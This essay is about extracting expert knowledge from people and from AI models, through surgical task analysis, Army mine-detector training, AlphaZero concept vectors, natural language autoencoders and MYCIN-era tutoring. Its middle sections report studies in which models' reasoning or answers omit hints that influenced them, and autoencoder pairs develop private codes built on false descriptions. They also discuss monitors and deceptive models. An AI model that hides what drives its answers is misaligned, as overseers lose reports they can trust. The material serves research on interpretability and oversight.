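Sullivan and colleagues attribute the gaps to automated skill. A beginner learns a procedure as a set of facts and instructions and has to think about each one. After years of practice, the steps blend together and run without conscious attention, which makes the expert faster. But the expert can no longer inspect the separate steps, so they leave some out when describing the procedure. This resembles Polanyi's point about faces, except that the surgeon could once have stated much of what is now missing.

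The explanation fits reasonably well with the surgeons naming more steps than they explained, and with detailed questions drawing out items that general requests did not. Alternatively, good teachers may hold things back on purpose to avoid overwhelming a beginner. Sullivan and colleagues tried to rule this out by telling the surgeons to include everything and by giving them the second chance. Neither study observed automation directly, though, and a surgeon might also skip a step because it seems too obvious to mention.

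The percentages are less certain than they look. Each study tested three people from one university. In the colonoscopy study, one analyst did all the interviews, and the surgeons' teaching was scored against a list drawn from their own later answers because no independent list of the correct steps existed. Three other surgeons helped build the cricothyrotomy list, so an expert with a different technique could appear to have forgotten a step. Both studies also scored only the words in transcripts, and a junior doctor standing beside the surgeon would have seen some of what the words left out.

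Surgery may also be a hard case, since so much of the skill is manual. In *The nature of expertise and its elicitation for business expert systems*, D'Agapeyeff objected to the general belief among AI researchers that eliciting expertise is extremely onerous. D'Agapeyeff suggested, based on one company's experience of building expert systems, that it can be fairly simple, rather difficult or virtually impossible, depending on the expert and the expertise. A loan officer who must justify each refusal in writing has probably had more practice at explaining decisions than a surgeon.

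The work is slow for procedures like these. The psychologist Robert Hoffman proposed comparing methods by their yield, the number of informative propositions they produce per minute of effort. Sullivan and colleagues estimate that their analysis took about 30 hours. The printed checklists contain 26 steps and 16 decisions, so the team obtained one entry roughly every 43 minutes. An entry such as "remove polyps" would break down into several propositions, so the yield by Hoffman's measure would be higher. Shadbolt and colleagues point out that any such count depends on how the researchers choose to write the knowledge down, so a compact, well-organised record can look smaller than a repetitive one.

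### Whether trainees do better

A fuller description helps an overseer only if people can learn from it. Campbell and colleagues tested this by randomly assigning 26 medical students and junior surgeons to two versions of a cricothyrotomy course. Both groups had a lecture, watched a demonstration and practised on a model with feedback. For one group, the slides, the instructor's script and a practice aid came from the interviews with the six surgeons.

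Five surgeons then watched the trainees operate on a model, without knowing which course each trainee had taken. The group with the new materials averaged 17.75 out of 19 and the other group averaged 15.14, a large difference of about 1.1 standard deviations. The groups' scores on a written test of the same procedure did not differ significantly, so that test alone would not have shown the benefit.

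The comparison was not entirely fair. The scoring checklist came from the same interviews as the new course, and the trainees had practised with an aid based on that checklist. The two groups also had different instructors, and the new course's instructor was one of the surgeons interviewed for it. It is unclear how trainees in the new course averaged 18.17 on the written test when the matching test before the course had a maximum of 17 points. Nobody tested the trainees again later to see whether the gain lasted.

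In a 2013 meta-analysis, *Cognitive Task Analysis–Based Training*, Colleen Tofel-Grehl and David Feldon combined the results of many such comparisons and found an average advantage of 0.87 standard deviations for training based on cognitive task analysis. If scores are normally distributed, the average trainee would score higher than about 80% of the comparison group. They cautioned that they had relatively few studies and that the benefit varied considerably with the method of analysis and the setting. Some of the benefit could also come from the problem in Campbell's trial, because scoring trainees on a list drawn from the interviews favours those who studied that list.

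Results with real patients don't have this problem. Militello reports that the sepsis training has made doctors better at recognizing the condition and has improved their patients' outcomes.

### Teaching soldiers to find mines

The best-documented success comes from the US Army. In 1991 it tested a handheld metal detector, the AN/PSS-12, shortly before introducing it. Soldiers found nearly all the mines with plenty of metal, but only 3% of the dummies representing the M14, a small plastic mine with very little metal. The Army later asked James Staszewski, a psychologist at Carnegie Mellon University who had studied exceptional memory, to look into the training.

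Some people did much better with the same detector. One was Floyd Rockwell, a Vietnam veteran who cleared mines for a humanitarian group. Minkel's *Swept Up in Land Mines* describes how Staszewski filmed Rockwell and a protégé searching a test ground for disarmed mines, recording the detector's position, its clicks and the thoughts the two men spoke aloud.

Army instructions told soldiers to sweep the detector at three feet per second. The experts moved it at one foot per second and overlapped their sweeps. They also noted where the sound began and ended to build a mental picture of the buried object's outline, which they compared with shapes they knew. *PETALS* (Jayatilaka, Sengeh and colleagues, 2018) shows a small round outline for an anti-personnel mine and a larger, roughly box-shaped one for an anti-vehicle mine.

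Staszewski based a course on this analysis. Soldiers practised each part of the technique and got immediate feedback. The trainers made targets by putting small metal parts inside hockey pucks. The training aids cost less than $7,000 in total.

Staszewski (2002), in *Mine detection expertise and training based on expert skill*, first tested 20 combat engineers who had just finished the standard Army training. Together they found 57% of the dummy mines, but only 16% of the M14s. Some of them then spent 12 to 15 hours on the new course, after which they found 94% of the dummies. Eight of these soldiers later searched a gravel road for real mines that could not explode. They found 97%, including every M14, and each scored at least 90%.

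Practice may explain part of the gain, since the trained soldiers had many extra hours of it with feedback. Results from a much shorter course suggest that practice doesn't explain all of the gain. In September 2001, Army instructors gave soldiers a 20- to 30-minute class on the new technique and a few minutes each to try it. Detection of M14 dummies rose from 17% to 75%, and of the two types with plenty of metal from about 73% to 94%. The instructors had no time to teach shape recognition in detail, so most of this gain probably came from the new way of sweeping. However, there was no control group, and the soldiers searched the training lanes twice, so some may have remembered where the targets were.

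Staszewski's claim that the trained group's detection rate was three times the control group's is also hard to reconcile with his other figures. It would put the control group at about 31%, well below the 57% that both groups scored together at the start. The improvement on real mines doesn't depend on this comparison, and the Army found the evidence strong enough to replace its old training in 2002. Staszewski reports in a later summary, *Cognitive Models of Human Expertise and their Scientific and Practical Value*, that the Army also adopted a second course he had designed in the same way for a newer detector.

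Trainees can score well at finding mines without having learned to tell them from scrap metal, as happened with the newer detector, the AN/PSS-14. It adds radar to the metal detector, which should help the operator tell a mine from a nail or a spent cartridge. Hancock (2006), in *Decay in AN/PSS-14 Operator Skill at 30, 60, & 90 Days*, put about fifty young men through the Army's training. In the test at the end, the typical trainee found all nine dummy mines, but he recognised only about 21% of the scrap metal he found as scrap and marked the rest as mines. An expert from the manufacturer searched two of the lanes and identified all 18 mines and 59 of the 60 pieces of scrap.

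The trainees nearly matched the expert on mines found alone. Hancock could not tell whether the course taught the wrong radar technique, the trainees failed to carry it out, or the detector was limited. The expert's score makes the detector less likely to be the main cause. The Army had accepted improvements to the course that Schweitzer, Davis and colleagues recommended, but the version its contractor taught left many of them out.

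The skill also faded quickly. Hancock cites a 2003 assessment in Afghanistan in which operators found 73.6% of mines after a month without using the detector and 98.6% after a refresher course.

### When the expert is a model

Staszewski's approach should suit AI models well, because it didn't depend on Rockwell being able to explain himself. Staszewski watched what the experts did, worked out what set them apart, and tested his account by teaching it to other people. Researchers can also question a model as often as they like, which lets them settle some points that a human expert can only guess at. For example, the paediatrician had to imagine how she would have treated a child with warm hands, but researchers can change that detail in the record they give a model and see whether its recommendation changes.

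Finding the gaps in a model's account is harder. The cricothyrotomy researchers knew what their experts had left out because other surgeons had helped write the full list. When only one model has the knowledge, no such list exists. A second model might help make one, but it could leave out the same things if it had similar training.

Gaps in an explanation may also matter more when the expert is a model. A soldier told to slow down could work out the right grip and walking pace himself, because he had the same arms, ears and detector as Rockwell. A trainee surgeon can likewise fill in part of an incomplete explanation by trying the movement. A model trained on millions of blood tests has no body and did not go to medical school, so a doctor has no similar experience to draw on when the model's explanation skips a step.

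Prompting may also recover less from a model than from a surgeon. According to Sullivan and colleagues, surgeons begin with knowledge they can state and lose access to it through practice, so a good question may bring some of it back. A model that learned a pattern during training may never have had it in words. If the doctor presses it for the missing steps, it may produce an explanation that sounds like a surgeon's recollection but has little to do with how it reached its advice.

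## Getting knowledge out of a model

Suppose the doctor wants to know why the model advises this patient to stop taking the blood thinner. The simplest way is to ask it. A researcher could instead change one blood result at a time and see when the advice changes, or could record the network's internal activity, as long lists of numbers, and look for patterns that explain the advice. These methods may give different answers. For example, the model's explanation might cite the patient's age even though its advice changes only with the platelet count.

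### Asking the model

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and an overseer can often read it. To test whether the reasoning includes what influenced the answer, researchers plant a hint. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes the usual procedure. The researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again, adding that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C, an option the model did not choose the first time. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

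A model's reasoning often doesn't reveal what influenced its answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites a 2025 Anthropic study in which the reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 was faithful as little as 25% of the time for some kinds of hint. Some newer models mention the hint in their reasoning but leave it out of the answer. In *Lie to Me* (2026), OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B mentioned hints in 93.0% of its reasoning and in none of its answers. For Step-3.5-Flash, the figures were 97.8% and 3.0%. A doctor who reads only the final recommendation would miss nearly all of these influences.

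Those counts are rough because they come from keyword searches. More careful grading doesn't remove the uncertainty, because the graders disagree. In the same study, a Claude model rated 69.7% of the reasoning faithful overall, while an automatic pipeline that combined keyword patterns with another model rated 82.6% faithful. Hints that applied social pressure produced less faithful reasoning than hints that invited the model to break a rule. This matters for overseers because they apply social pressure whenever they mention what they already think. A doctor who says "I was planning to stop it anyway" may receive a list of medical reasons that leaves out the remark.

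*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* partly defends the models, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, just as someone who picks a restaurant on a friend's advice may truthfully explain the choice by praising the food. Reasoning can also mention the hint when the hint had no effect on it. The experiments used small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, so they are weak evidence about the strongest ones.

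Even a perfect score on hints would not answer the doctor's question. The researchers wrote the hint, so they know what a complete explanation should mention, but they can't know this for the pattern the model found in the blood tests.

Newer models also do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. OpenAI similarly found that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

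### Studying what it does

Hint experiments depend on the model's behaviour as well as on what it writes. The researchers know the hint mattered because adding it changed the answer, whatever reasons the model gave. They can test a medical model the same way.

This works well when the researchers already suspect something, but it is slower when they don't, because the pattern may involve several results at once. A panel of 20 blood results contains 190 pairs and 1,140 sets of three. A doctor who found the right set would know which results matter, but not what they have in common.

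Chess players have learned a good deal from studying AlphaZero's games, where they noticed habits such as pushing the pawns at the edges of the board. The 2022 study *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* combined this approach with a search for human chess concepts inside the network. Although AlphaZero had never seen a human game, many of these concepts became detectable in its activity during training, around the same time that its knowledge of openings developed rapidly.

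Schut and colleagues object that people who study AlphaZero's games see them through concepts they already have. A strong player will recognise an attack on the king, but may not notice an idea that combines familiar features in an unfamiliar way. To find such ideas, they searched AlphaZero's internal activity without deciding in advance which concepts to look for.

### From a search tree to a concept

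AlphaZero chooses its moves with a neural network and a search. The network suggests promising moves and estimates who is winning. The search tries those moves, then the replies to them, and so on, building a tree of possible continuations. It returns most often to the branches that look best, and records how often it visits each branch and an estimate of the branch's value.

The tree therefore contains the line of play AlphaZero prefers and many it considered and rejected. Schut and colleagues assume that some idea explains the preference. The chosen line may contain more of something desirable, such as active pieces, or avoid something undesirable, such as losing a piece. If two lines have similar values and visit counts, the choice between them may be arbitrary, so the researchers discard the pair.

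Any two lines differ in many ways, most of them irrelevant, so the researchers compare the chosen line with several rejected ones, including some that follow it for a few moves before branching off. An idea that explains the preference in every comparison is less likely to do so by coincidence.

They also wanted ideas that AlphaZero had learned late in its training. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, describes how they compared two versions of the program and kept only positions where the two disagreed about the best move. The stronger version was rated 75 points higher on the Elo scale, which rates chess players, so it should score about 0.61 points per game against the weaker one, with a draw counting as half a point.

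Every position in a line produces its own list of numbers, z, inside the network. A concept vector, v, is a direction in this internal activity that stands for an idea the network uses. To measure how strongly the idea is present in a position, the researchers multiply each number in v by the matching number in z and add up the results, which gives the score v·z. They then look for the v that solves this problem:

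minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + … + |vₙ|

such that v·z(chosen) ≥ v·z(rejected) at every step

If the idea is something AlphaZero avoids, the inequality points the other way. Minimising the sum of the absolute values of the entries in v pushes most of them to zero, and this sparsity leaves out irrelevant information.

A vector of zeros meets these conditions but is useless. It gives every position a score of 0, which satisfies every inequality, and it has the smallest possible sum. A working version has to rule it out. The following toy example does this by requiring the chosen line to score at least 1 more than the rejected line at each step. Each position in the example has only three numbers.

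| | Chosen line | Rejected line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | (3, 1, 2) | (1, 2, 2) | (2, −1, 0) |
| Step 2 | (4, 2, 1) | (2, 1, 3) | (2, 1, −2) |

At step 2, the vector (0, 0, −0.5) gives the chosen line a score of −0.5 and the rejected line −1.5, so the chosen line leads by 1, as required. But at step 1 both lines score −1, so this vector fails.

The vector (1, 1, 0) passes both steps, with leads of 1 and 3, and its absolute values add up to 2. The vector (0.5, 0, 0) also passes, with scores of 1.5 against 0.5 at step 1 and 2 against 1 at step 2, and its sum is only 0.5. No other passing vector has a sum this small, so this is the solution. In this small example, whatever the first number measures is enough to explain both preferences.

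The AlphaZero layer where the researchers did most of their work represents each position as 16,384 unlabeled numbers. To see what a vector might mean, the researchers search for other positions where the same inequalities hold. In one such position, most players would use a rook to continue an attack on the black king. AlphaZero instead retreats its queen to start moving its pieces to the other side of the board. This plan is slow and gives Black time to respond, but it is the only one that keeps White's advantage.

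Before looking for new concepts, Schut and colleagues tested the method on concepts that people had already labelled. They built vectors from some of the labelled positions and checked whether the inequalities held on the rest. In the main layer, the inequalities held 99% of the time for vectors representing particular pieces and 92% for strategic themes, but only 76% for the concepts used by Stockfish, a conventional chess program. Ten examples were often enough to find the vector for a piece. These results make it reasonable to trust the method on simple concepts, and somewhat less so on complicated ones.

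The method would need changes for a medical model, because a program that reads a set of blood tests and gives one answer has no search tree of rejected alternatives. Researchers could perhaps compare patients for whom the model recommends stopping the drug with very similar patients for whom it recommends continuing. They would also have less reason to trust the model's recommendations than AlphaZero's moves, because chess offers quick evidence that AlphaZero plays better than people do.

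### Which candidates survive

Most of the vectors are not worth showing to anyone, because they represent familiar ideas or fit only a single position. Schut and colleagues use two filters to remove them.

One filter tests whether a concept can be taught to another program. The researchers search backward through saved versions of AlphaZero for one that has not yet learned the concept, meaning that it picks the same move as the final version in less than 20% of the relevant positions. They train this student to imitate the final version's moves on some of the positions, then test it on the rest. If the vector represents a usable concept, training on some positions should improve the student's moves on the others.

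Any extra practice might improve the student, so the researchers also trained another copy on random positions from AlphaZero's games. For the concepts they plotted, the student trained on the relevant positions improved much more. After 50 passes through a small set of examples, it reached a level that would have taken 10,000 to 100,000 steps of ordinary training.

This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates. The earlier version of the paper gives that figure where it describes the choice of student, so some candidates may have been removed because no saved version of AlphaZero had little enough knowledge of them to be the student. The figure is therefore an imprecise measure of how much of AlphaZero's knowledge is hard to teach.

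The other filter tests whether the concept is new to people. The researchers ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games through the network. In the main layer, AlphaZero's positions produced activity that varied in 8,269 independent directions, compared with 7,857 for the human positions. So AlphaZero's games seemed to contain something that the human games did not.

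For each candidate, they try to rebuild the concept vector from the directions found in each set of games:

novelty = error using human games − error using AlphaZero's games

Suppose the human games in the toy example vary only in the second and third numbers, while AlphaZero's vary in the first and second. The human directions cannot rebuild any of the concept vector, (0.5, 0, 0), which leaves a squared error of 0.5² = 0.25. AlphaZero's directions rebuild it exactly, so their error is 0 and the novelty score is 0.25 − 0 = 0.25. Schut and colleagues repeat the comparison with different numbers of directions and keep a concept only if AlphaZero's directions give the smaller error every time.

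This removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the teaching test. Together, the filters kept about 17 of every 1,000 candidates. Four grandmasters tried puzzles based on the remaining concepts, and their results improved after they studied AlphaZero's solutions.

The novelty score is a rough guide to what people know. Grandmasters may understand a plan but rarely play it, perhaps because it takes too long or because opponents know how to prevent it. Such a plan would rarely appear in the human games and could be mistaken for a discovery. The student in the teaching test also has the same design as its teacher, so its success doesn't guarantee that a person could learn the concept.

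### Whether the network uses the concept

A vector can match AlphaZero's choices without having any influence on them. To test for influence, Schut and colleagues change the network's activity and see whether its moves change too. They replace z with

(1 − α)z + αβ(‖z‖/‖v‖)v

‖z‖ and ‖v‖ are the lengths of the vectors, and α and β control the size of the change. Suppose we start from the rejected position (1, 2, 2) in step 1 of the toy example, with α set to 0.5 and β to 1. The position has length 3 and v has length 0.5, so the new activity is (0.5, 1, 1) + (1.5, 0, 0) = (2, 1, 1). Its concept score rises from 0.5 to 1. The real experiment used a much smaller β of 0.01, which gave the best overall results of the values the researchers compared.

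The researchers tried this on a puzzle set with 100 positions for each strategic theme. Amplifying the vector for a theme could make the network choose a correct move more often, and the vectors that had done best in the earlier tests helped the most. So the vectors probably capture something that affects the network's moves. But the puzzles covered themes that people had already named, so the experiment supports the method in general and doesn't establish that AlphaZero uses any particular new concept.

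### Turning activity into text

A vector and a set of chess puzzles suit a grandmaster, who is used to learning from examples, but most overseers would rather read a sentence. A natural language autoencoder is meant to provide one. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a version built from two copies of the language model being studied. One copy, the verbalizer, receives the numbers that represent the model's internal activity at a single point in a text and describes them in English. The other, the reconstructor, predicts the original numbers from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the predicted numbers are close to the originals.

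Researchers use the round trip because they can't check the descriptions directly. As Anthropic explains in its summary of the work, they don't know what the activity means, so they have no correct description to compare with. After full training, the descriptions recover between 0.6 and 0.8 of the variation in the activity, where 0 is no better than always guessing the average and 1 is perfect. The missing 20% to 40% could include the knowledge that is hardest to put into words.

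The tool has already helped researchers trace a fault in an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. In one Russian case, the tool's descriptions suggested that the model had fixed on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. The user had mentioned vodka, but the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed the word to "champagne". The descriptions led them to the cause, a batch of training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the replies.

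Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether the descriptions relate to what the model does next. They gave Claude the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", and the description at that point mentioned a rabbit. They rewrote the description to be about a mouse, used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activity, and added the difference to the model's own activity. When they added enough of this difference, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit" and usually chose "mouse" or "house". The steering worked only about half the time, and some of the verses were odd.

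The descriptions can also be wrong. The tool might describe a text about a historical dynasty by naming a king the text never mentions. The general theme is usually right even when the details are not, and a claim that recurs in the descriptions of several neighbouring words is more likely to be true. That may be good enough for an investigator looking for leads, but it is less useful to the doctor, who needs to know which clotting factor the model responded to.

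Accurate reconstruction does not guarantee a true description, either. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) tested pairs of verbalizers and reconstructors in an artificial setting with known correct answers. The pairs consistently developed private codes in which reconstruction depended on false wording. Suppose a verbalizer always mentions a letter from Vienna when the text is about money. The reconstructor can learn that the letter means money and recreate the activity well, but a human reader learns something false. Rewarding the verbalizer for well-grounded claims raised its score, but only by changing which sentences counted.

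A description can also identify a model's internal state without explaining it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) compares the tool with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activity into a weighted mixture of learned components that researchers label afterwards. A natural language autoencoder describes the activity directly in English. But training rewards a description for identifying the activity, and it can do that without explaining how the model gets from the activity to its answer.

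Some newer tests come closer to what an overseer needs. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses English essays by people with nine different native languages. The researchers ask the model to name the writer's native language, using 32 differently worded prompts, and separately check whether the tool's descriptions of the model's activity contain that information. Because they know the right answer, they can tell whether the tool has revealed something the model couldn't or wouldn't state. Knowledge that is new to everyone can't be checked this way, so success on this test would be encouraging but indirect evidence that the tool can reveal such knowledge.

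The tool may at least keep working after small changes to the model. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) studied four models and found that the tool still worked after light additional training, with a noticeable loss of quality only in the largest model. Companies update their models often, and rebuilding the tool each time would be expensive.

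In December 2026 Lindsey wrote that activity-to-text tools were forming the basis of monitors Anthropic runs in production but were not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Monitoring is also easier than teaching, because a monitor can be useful if it gets the theme right and prompts someone to investigate, whereas a lesson needs to have the details right too.

Researchers disagree about how much more they can hope to read from a model's internals. Lindsey says his team has shifted from trying to explain whole networks towards work that can help with safety within about 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced a similar change at Google DeepMind in December 2025. Cammarata, a researcher at the company Goodfire, is more hopeful. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that most individual neurons are understandable without a second model to untangle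 them. In an old image-recognition network whose last layer had seemed almost unreadable, ordinary improvements to the design made 99% to 100% of that layer's neurons easy to interpret. He presents his claim about neurons as a working hypothesis. If it holds for the largest language models, overseers might not need a translator model that can make things up.

### A signal in blood samples

Outside games and language, researchers can sometimes test an explanation drawn from a network without using the network. Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* studies Pleiades, a model from the company Prima Mente that analyzes DNA fragments that dying cells release into the blood. With an added classifier, Pleiades could distinguish people with Alzheimer's disease from people without it, but nobody knew which features of the fragments it was using.

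Goodfire first trained small programs to predict properties of a fragment from the model's activity. The programs could recover its length and its pattern of methylation, the chemical tags that help control genes. This showed that the activity contained the information, but not that the classifier relied on it. The researchers then used a sparse autoencoder to break the activity into components and estimated how much each one affected the diagnosis. Nine components accounted for most of the performance, and all nine correlated strongly with fragment length.

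The finding about fragment length was a surprise because earlier work on Alzheimer's had concentrated on methylation. Cancer researchers already used fragment length, and the model gave researchers a reason to examine it in Alzheimer's too.

Goodfire then built a much simpler classifier that anyone could inspect. The researchers started with seven measurements of fragment length in each of 354 regions of the genome, or 2,478 candidates, and kept the 11 that were most consistently useful. They fitted the classifier to data from 81 people and tested it on 25 others from a separate study. They measured the probability that it gives a randomly chosen patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy person, which would be 0.5 for random guessing.

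| Measurements used | Result on the separate group | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Mix of cell types | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

Fragment length did best of the three on its own, but the intervals overlap widely. With so few people, the true figure for fragment length could be close to chance or close to perfect. The combined classifier scored only 0.51 on people with Parkinson's disease, which suggests it had not simply learned to detect any brain damage.

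Goodfire cautions that the model may be responding to something other than the disease. For example, if patients' blood had been stored longer than everyone else's, that alone could make the fragments differ. Inspecting Pleiades more closely could not settle this, because its training data would have the same flaw. Researchers need new samples, and Goodfire reports that work on larger groups is under way.

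This knowledge is more convenient to extract than AlphaZero's, because a laboratory can measure the length of a DNA fragment without using Pleiades, and a doctor can understand the claim in a minute. With luck, the doctor with the blood thinner might also find that the model's pattern depends on one measurable quantity that nobody had thought to check.

### Enlisting the model's help

None of this work has the model adapt its explanation to the person who needs it. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the model hold a long conversation with a person, work out what that person already understands, and offer explanations and exercises to fill the gaps. The person would come to understand the model better, which Kim and colleagues treat as a goal in itself and not only as a means to better results.

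They illustrate this with an imagined version of AlphaZero that can talk. It notices that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with slow positional play, and it sets puzzles just beyond what the player can manage alone. The player can ask why another move would be worse, which the grandmasters in the AlphaZero study could not do because their lessons consisted of fixed puzzles and solutions.

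The examples are hypothetical, and the proposal would be hard to test. A conversation depends on both sides, so two people may receive different explanations of the same concept. If one learns more, researchers would have to work out whether the model taught better or the person asked better questions. Kim and colleagues suggest replacing people with other language models in some tests, while still measuring whether users do better at a real task. They also suggest ending each conversation with a written summary that other people can examine and criticise.

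A bigger weakness is that the method needs a cooperative model. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss important behaviour in a model trying to deceive its user, and that direct inspection may suit high-stakes cases better. In June 2025 they saw an opportunity to develop these methods while models were still largely cooperative and the models' knowledge was "not yet predominantly superhuman". In mathematics, at least, that opportunity has been shrinking quickly.

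They do propose combining conversation with inspection, an approach they call "open-model surgery". Researchers would question the model while changing its internal activity, much as surgeons talk to a patient who is awake during brain surgery. In the blood-thinner case, they might suppress the activity associated with a recent infection and ask the model to explain its new advice. If the advice changes to keep taking the drug, but the model's explanation is that infection is irrelevant, the doctor has a specific reason to distrust the explanation.

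## Rewriting the knowledge in a form people can use

Even if researchers recover the rule behind the model's advice about the blood thinner, and the rule is accurate, it may be of little use to the doctor. A computer only has to apply the rule, but a person also has to remember it, recognise the patients it fits and notice when it stops working. William Clancey, who joined the MYCIN project in 1975, learned how much this matters when he tried to adapt the program for teaching.

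MYCIN looked like ideal teaching material because specialists had supplied its 400 or so rules and anyone could read them in English. Clancey's tutoring program, GUIDON, took a medical student through a patient's case, let the student request facts and propose diagnoses, and compared the answers with MYCIN's rules. Another 200 rules controlled the teaching and contained no medicine, so Clancey could replace MYCIN's rules with those of an engineering program. After about an hour's work, GUIDON was giving tutorials on structural analysis.

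*From GUIDON to NEOMYCIN and HERACLES in Twenty Short Lessons* (Clancey, 1986) describes the session that made Clancey doubt the whole approach. A student suggested that a bacterium called Neisseria might be causing the infection and gave the patient's age, 34, as the reason. GUIDON replied that the age was not evidence for Neisseria, even though MYCIN had a rule linking Neisseria to patients between 15 and 55. The rule had other conditions that MYCIN hadn't checked yet, and GUIDON couldn't identify which condition was the medical reason for the conclusion. Some conditions aren't medical reasons at all. In another rule, which applies to alcoholic patients over 17, the age condition is there only to stop the program from asking whether a child is an alcoholic.

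### What one rule left out

One of MYCIN's simplest rules concerns an antibiotic:

*If the patient is under 8, do not prescribe tetracycline.*

A computer can apply the rule against giving tetracycline to young children without knowing the reason for it. Clancey's *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* explains that the drug binds to growing bones and teeth and turns the teeth permanently black, which people don't want. The rule itself doesn't show whether it prevents black teeth or deaths. A student who knows the reason will remember the rule more easily and will also know when to break it, such as when tetracycline is the only drug that could save a four-year-old's life.

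The specialists hadn't been withholding these reasons. When Clancey asked physicians to justify rules they believed and followed, they very often couldn't, or answered so slowly and tentatively that they clearly weren't reporting steps they normally went through.

It is also hard to know where an explanation should stop, since the next question about tetracycline leads into the chemistry of how molecules bind. Clancey says it can stop when it reaches something the learner already understands. For example, one rule goes straight from a low white blood cell count to three bacteria (E. coli, Pseudomonas and Klebsiella). He fills in the missing steps. A low count means weak defences, which leave the patient open to attack by bacteria that normally live harmlessly in the body, including these three. The expanded version is several times longer but much easier to learn.

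An explanation can help without being true. Medical students used to remember that low sugar in the spinal fluid points to bacterial meningitis by picturing the bacteria eating the sugar. Biologists have since discredited this account. It still works as a memory aid, but an overseer would need to know that it is only that, because reasoning from it about an unusual patient could lead to mistakes. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), Clancey is more modest about his own explanations than he had been earlier. He describes them as after-the-fact accounts of why someone wrote a rule, which help people interpret and improve the rule but don't prove it correct.

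MYCIN also asked its questions in no sensible order. In one consultation it asked about one bacterium by checking whether the patient was an alcoholic, then asked three questions about another, then returned to the first by asking whether the patient's spleen had been removed. The order depended largely on when people had typed in the rules. A student who imitated MYCIN would have learned to jump from one suspected bacterium to another.

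### Separating the strategy from the medicine

Clancey therefore rebuilt the program with a colleague, Reed Letsinger. *NEOMYCIN* describes how the new version kept the method of diagnosis separate from the medical facts. Much of the method came from recordings of Tim Beckett, a Stanford doctor known for his teaching. Beckett told students to ask a few general questions before "zeroing in", and to consider both the common and the serious causes of a complaint. None of this advice names a disease, so NEOMYCIN could store it as general rules. One part of the program might request a common cause of the suspected disorder, and another part would look it up in a catalogue of diseases.

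Clancey noticed the benefit when Beckett gave him practice cases. He lacked the medical knowledge to solve them, but he knew to consider serious and common causes, so he could at least ask what they were. Beckett's best student also followed the method closely. These are two favourable examples with no comparison group, so they don't show how much a typical student would gain.

NEOMYCIN did more to explain the order of the questions than the reasons behind each rule. Clancey worked on strategy because it seemed limited enough to cover thoroughly, whereas he considered the reasons a "bottomless pit". He also argued against building the reasons into every rule. Experienced doctors usually go straight from the signs to a conclusion, then use the causal story to check that everything fits. Students need that story to learn, but working through it for every patient would slow them down. The doctor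 with the blood thinner may also need two versions of the model's rule, a short one for ordinary use and a longer one to learn from and consult when a patient is unusual.

### The human window

Clancey asked what a rule should contain, while Donald Michie used chess endgames to study how much a person could remember and calculate. Van Emden and Vellino's *From Chinese Room to Human Window* explains Michie's answer by comparing different ways to program the same endgame.

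One way to play the chess endgame of king and pawn against king is to look up the best move in a table of every position. A table built in 1977 had 98,304 entries, one for each combination of 64 squares per king and 24 for the pawn, with mirror images counted once. Using the table takes no calculation, but nobody could memorise it, and the entries don't include reasons for the moves. The opposite method is a short program that contains only the rules of chess and searches every continuation. A person can soon understand this program but can't carry it out mentally. If each side has about six legal moves, looking four moves ahead for both players means considering 6⁸, or about 1.7 million, sequences.

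People can execute the table without understanding it, and they can understand the search but can't execute it. Michie's human window lies between the two and contains the methods that people can both understand and execute.

Chess players have long used a method of this kind for one part of the pawn endgame. When White's king is too far away to help, players picture a square with one side running from the pawn to the far edge of the board. Black's king catches the pawn if it can get inside the square. A white pawn on a4 needs four moves to reach a8, so the corners of its square are a4, a8, e8 and e4. If Black's king is on f5 and it is Black's turn, the king steps to e5, inside the square, and catches the pawn. If it is White's turn, the pawn advances to a5, and the square shrinks and reaches only the d-file. The king can't get there in one move, so the pawn becomes a queen.

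A single picture replaces a large part of the table and nearly all of the search. It can fail if White's king is close enough to interfere, or if the pawn hasn't moved yet and can advance two squares at once. A player who learns the picture without these exceptions will sometimes lose to an opponent who plays from the table.

Michie allowed that some problems might have no human window. Queen against rook is much harder than the pawn endgame, and Ken Thompson of Bell Labs built a table for it with about 4 million entries. Chess masters could normally win with the queen against any human opponent, but at a conference in Toronto in 1977, two strong players, Hans Berliner and Lawrence Day, repeatedly failed to beat the table. They wanted to know the ideas behind its defence, but Thompson couldn't tell them, because the table contained only positions and moves.

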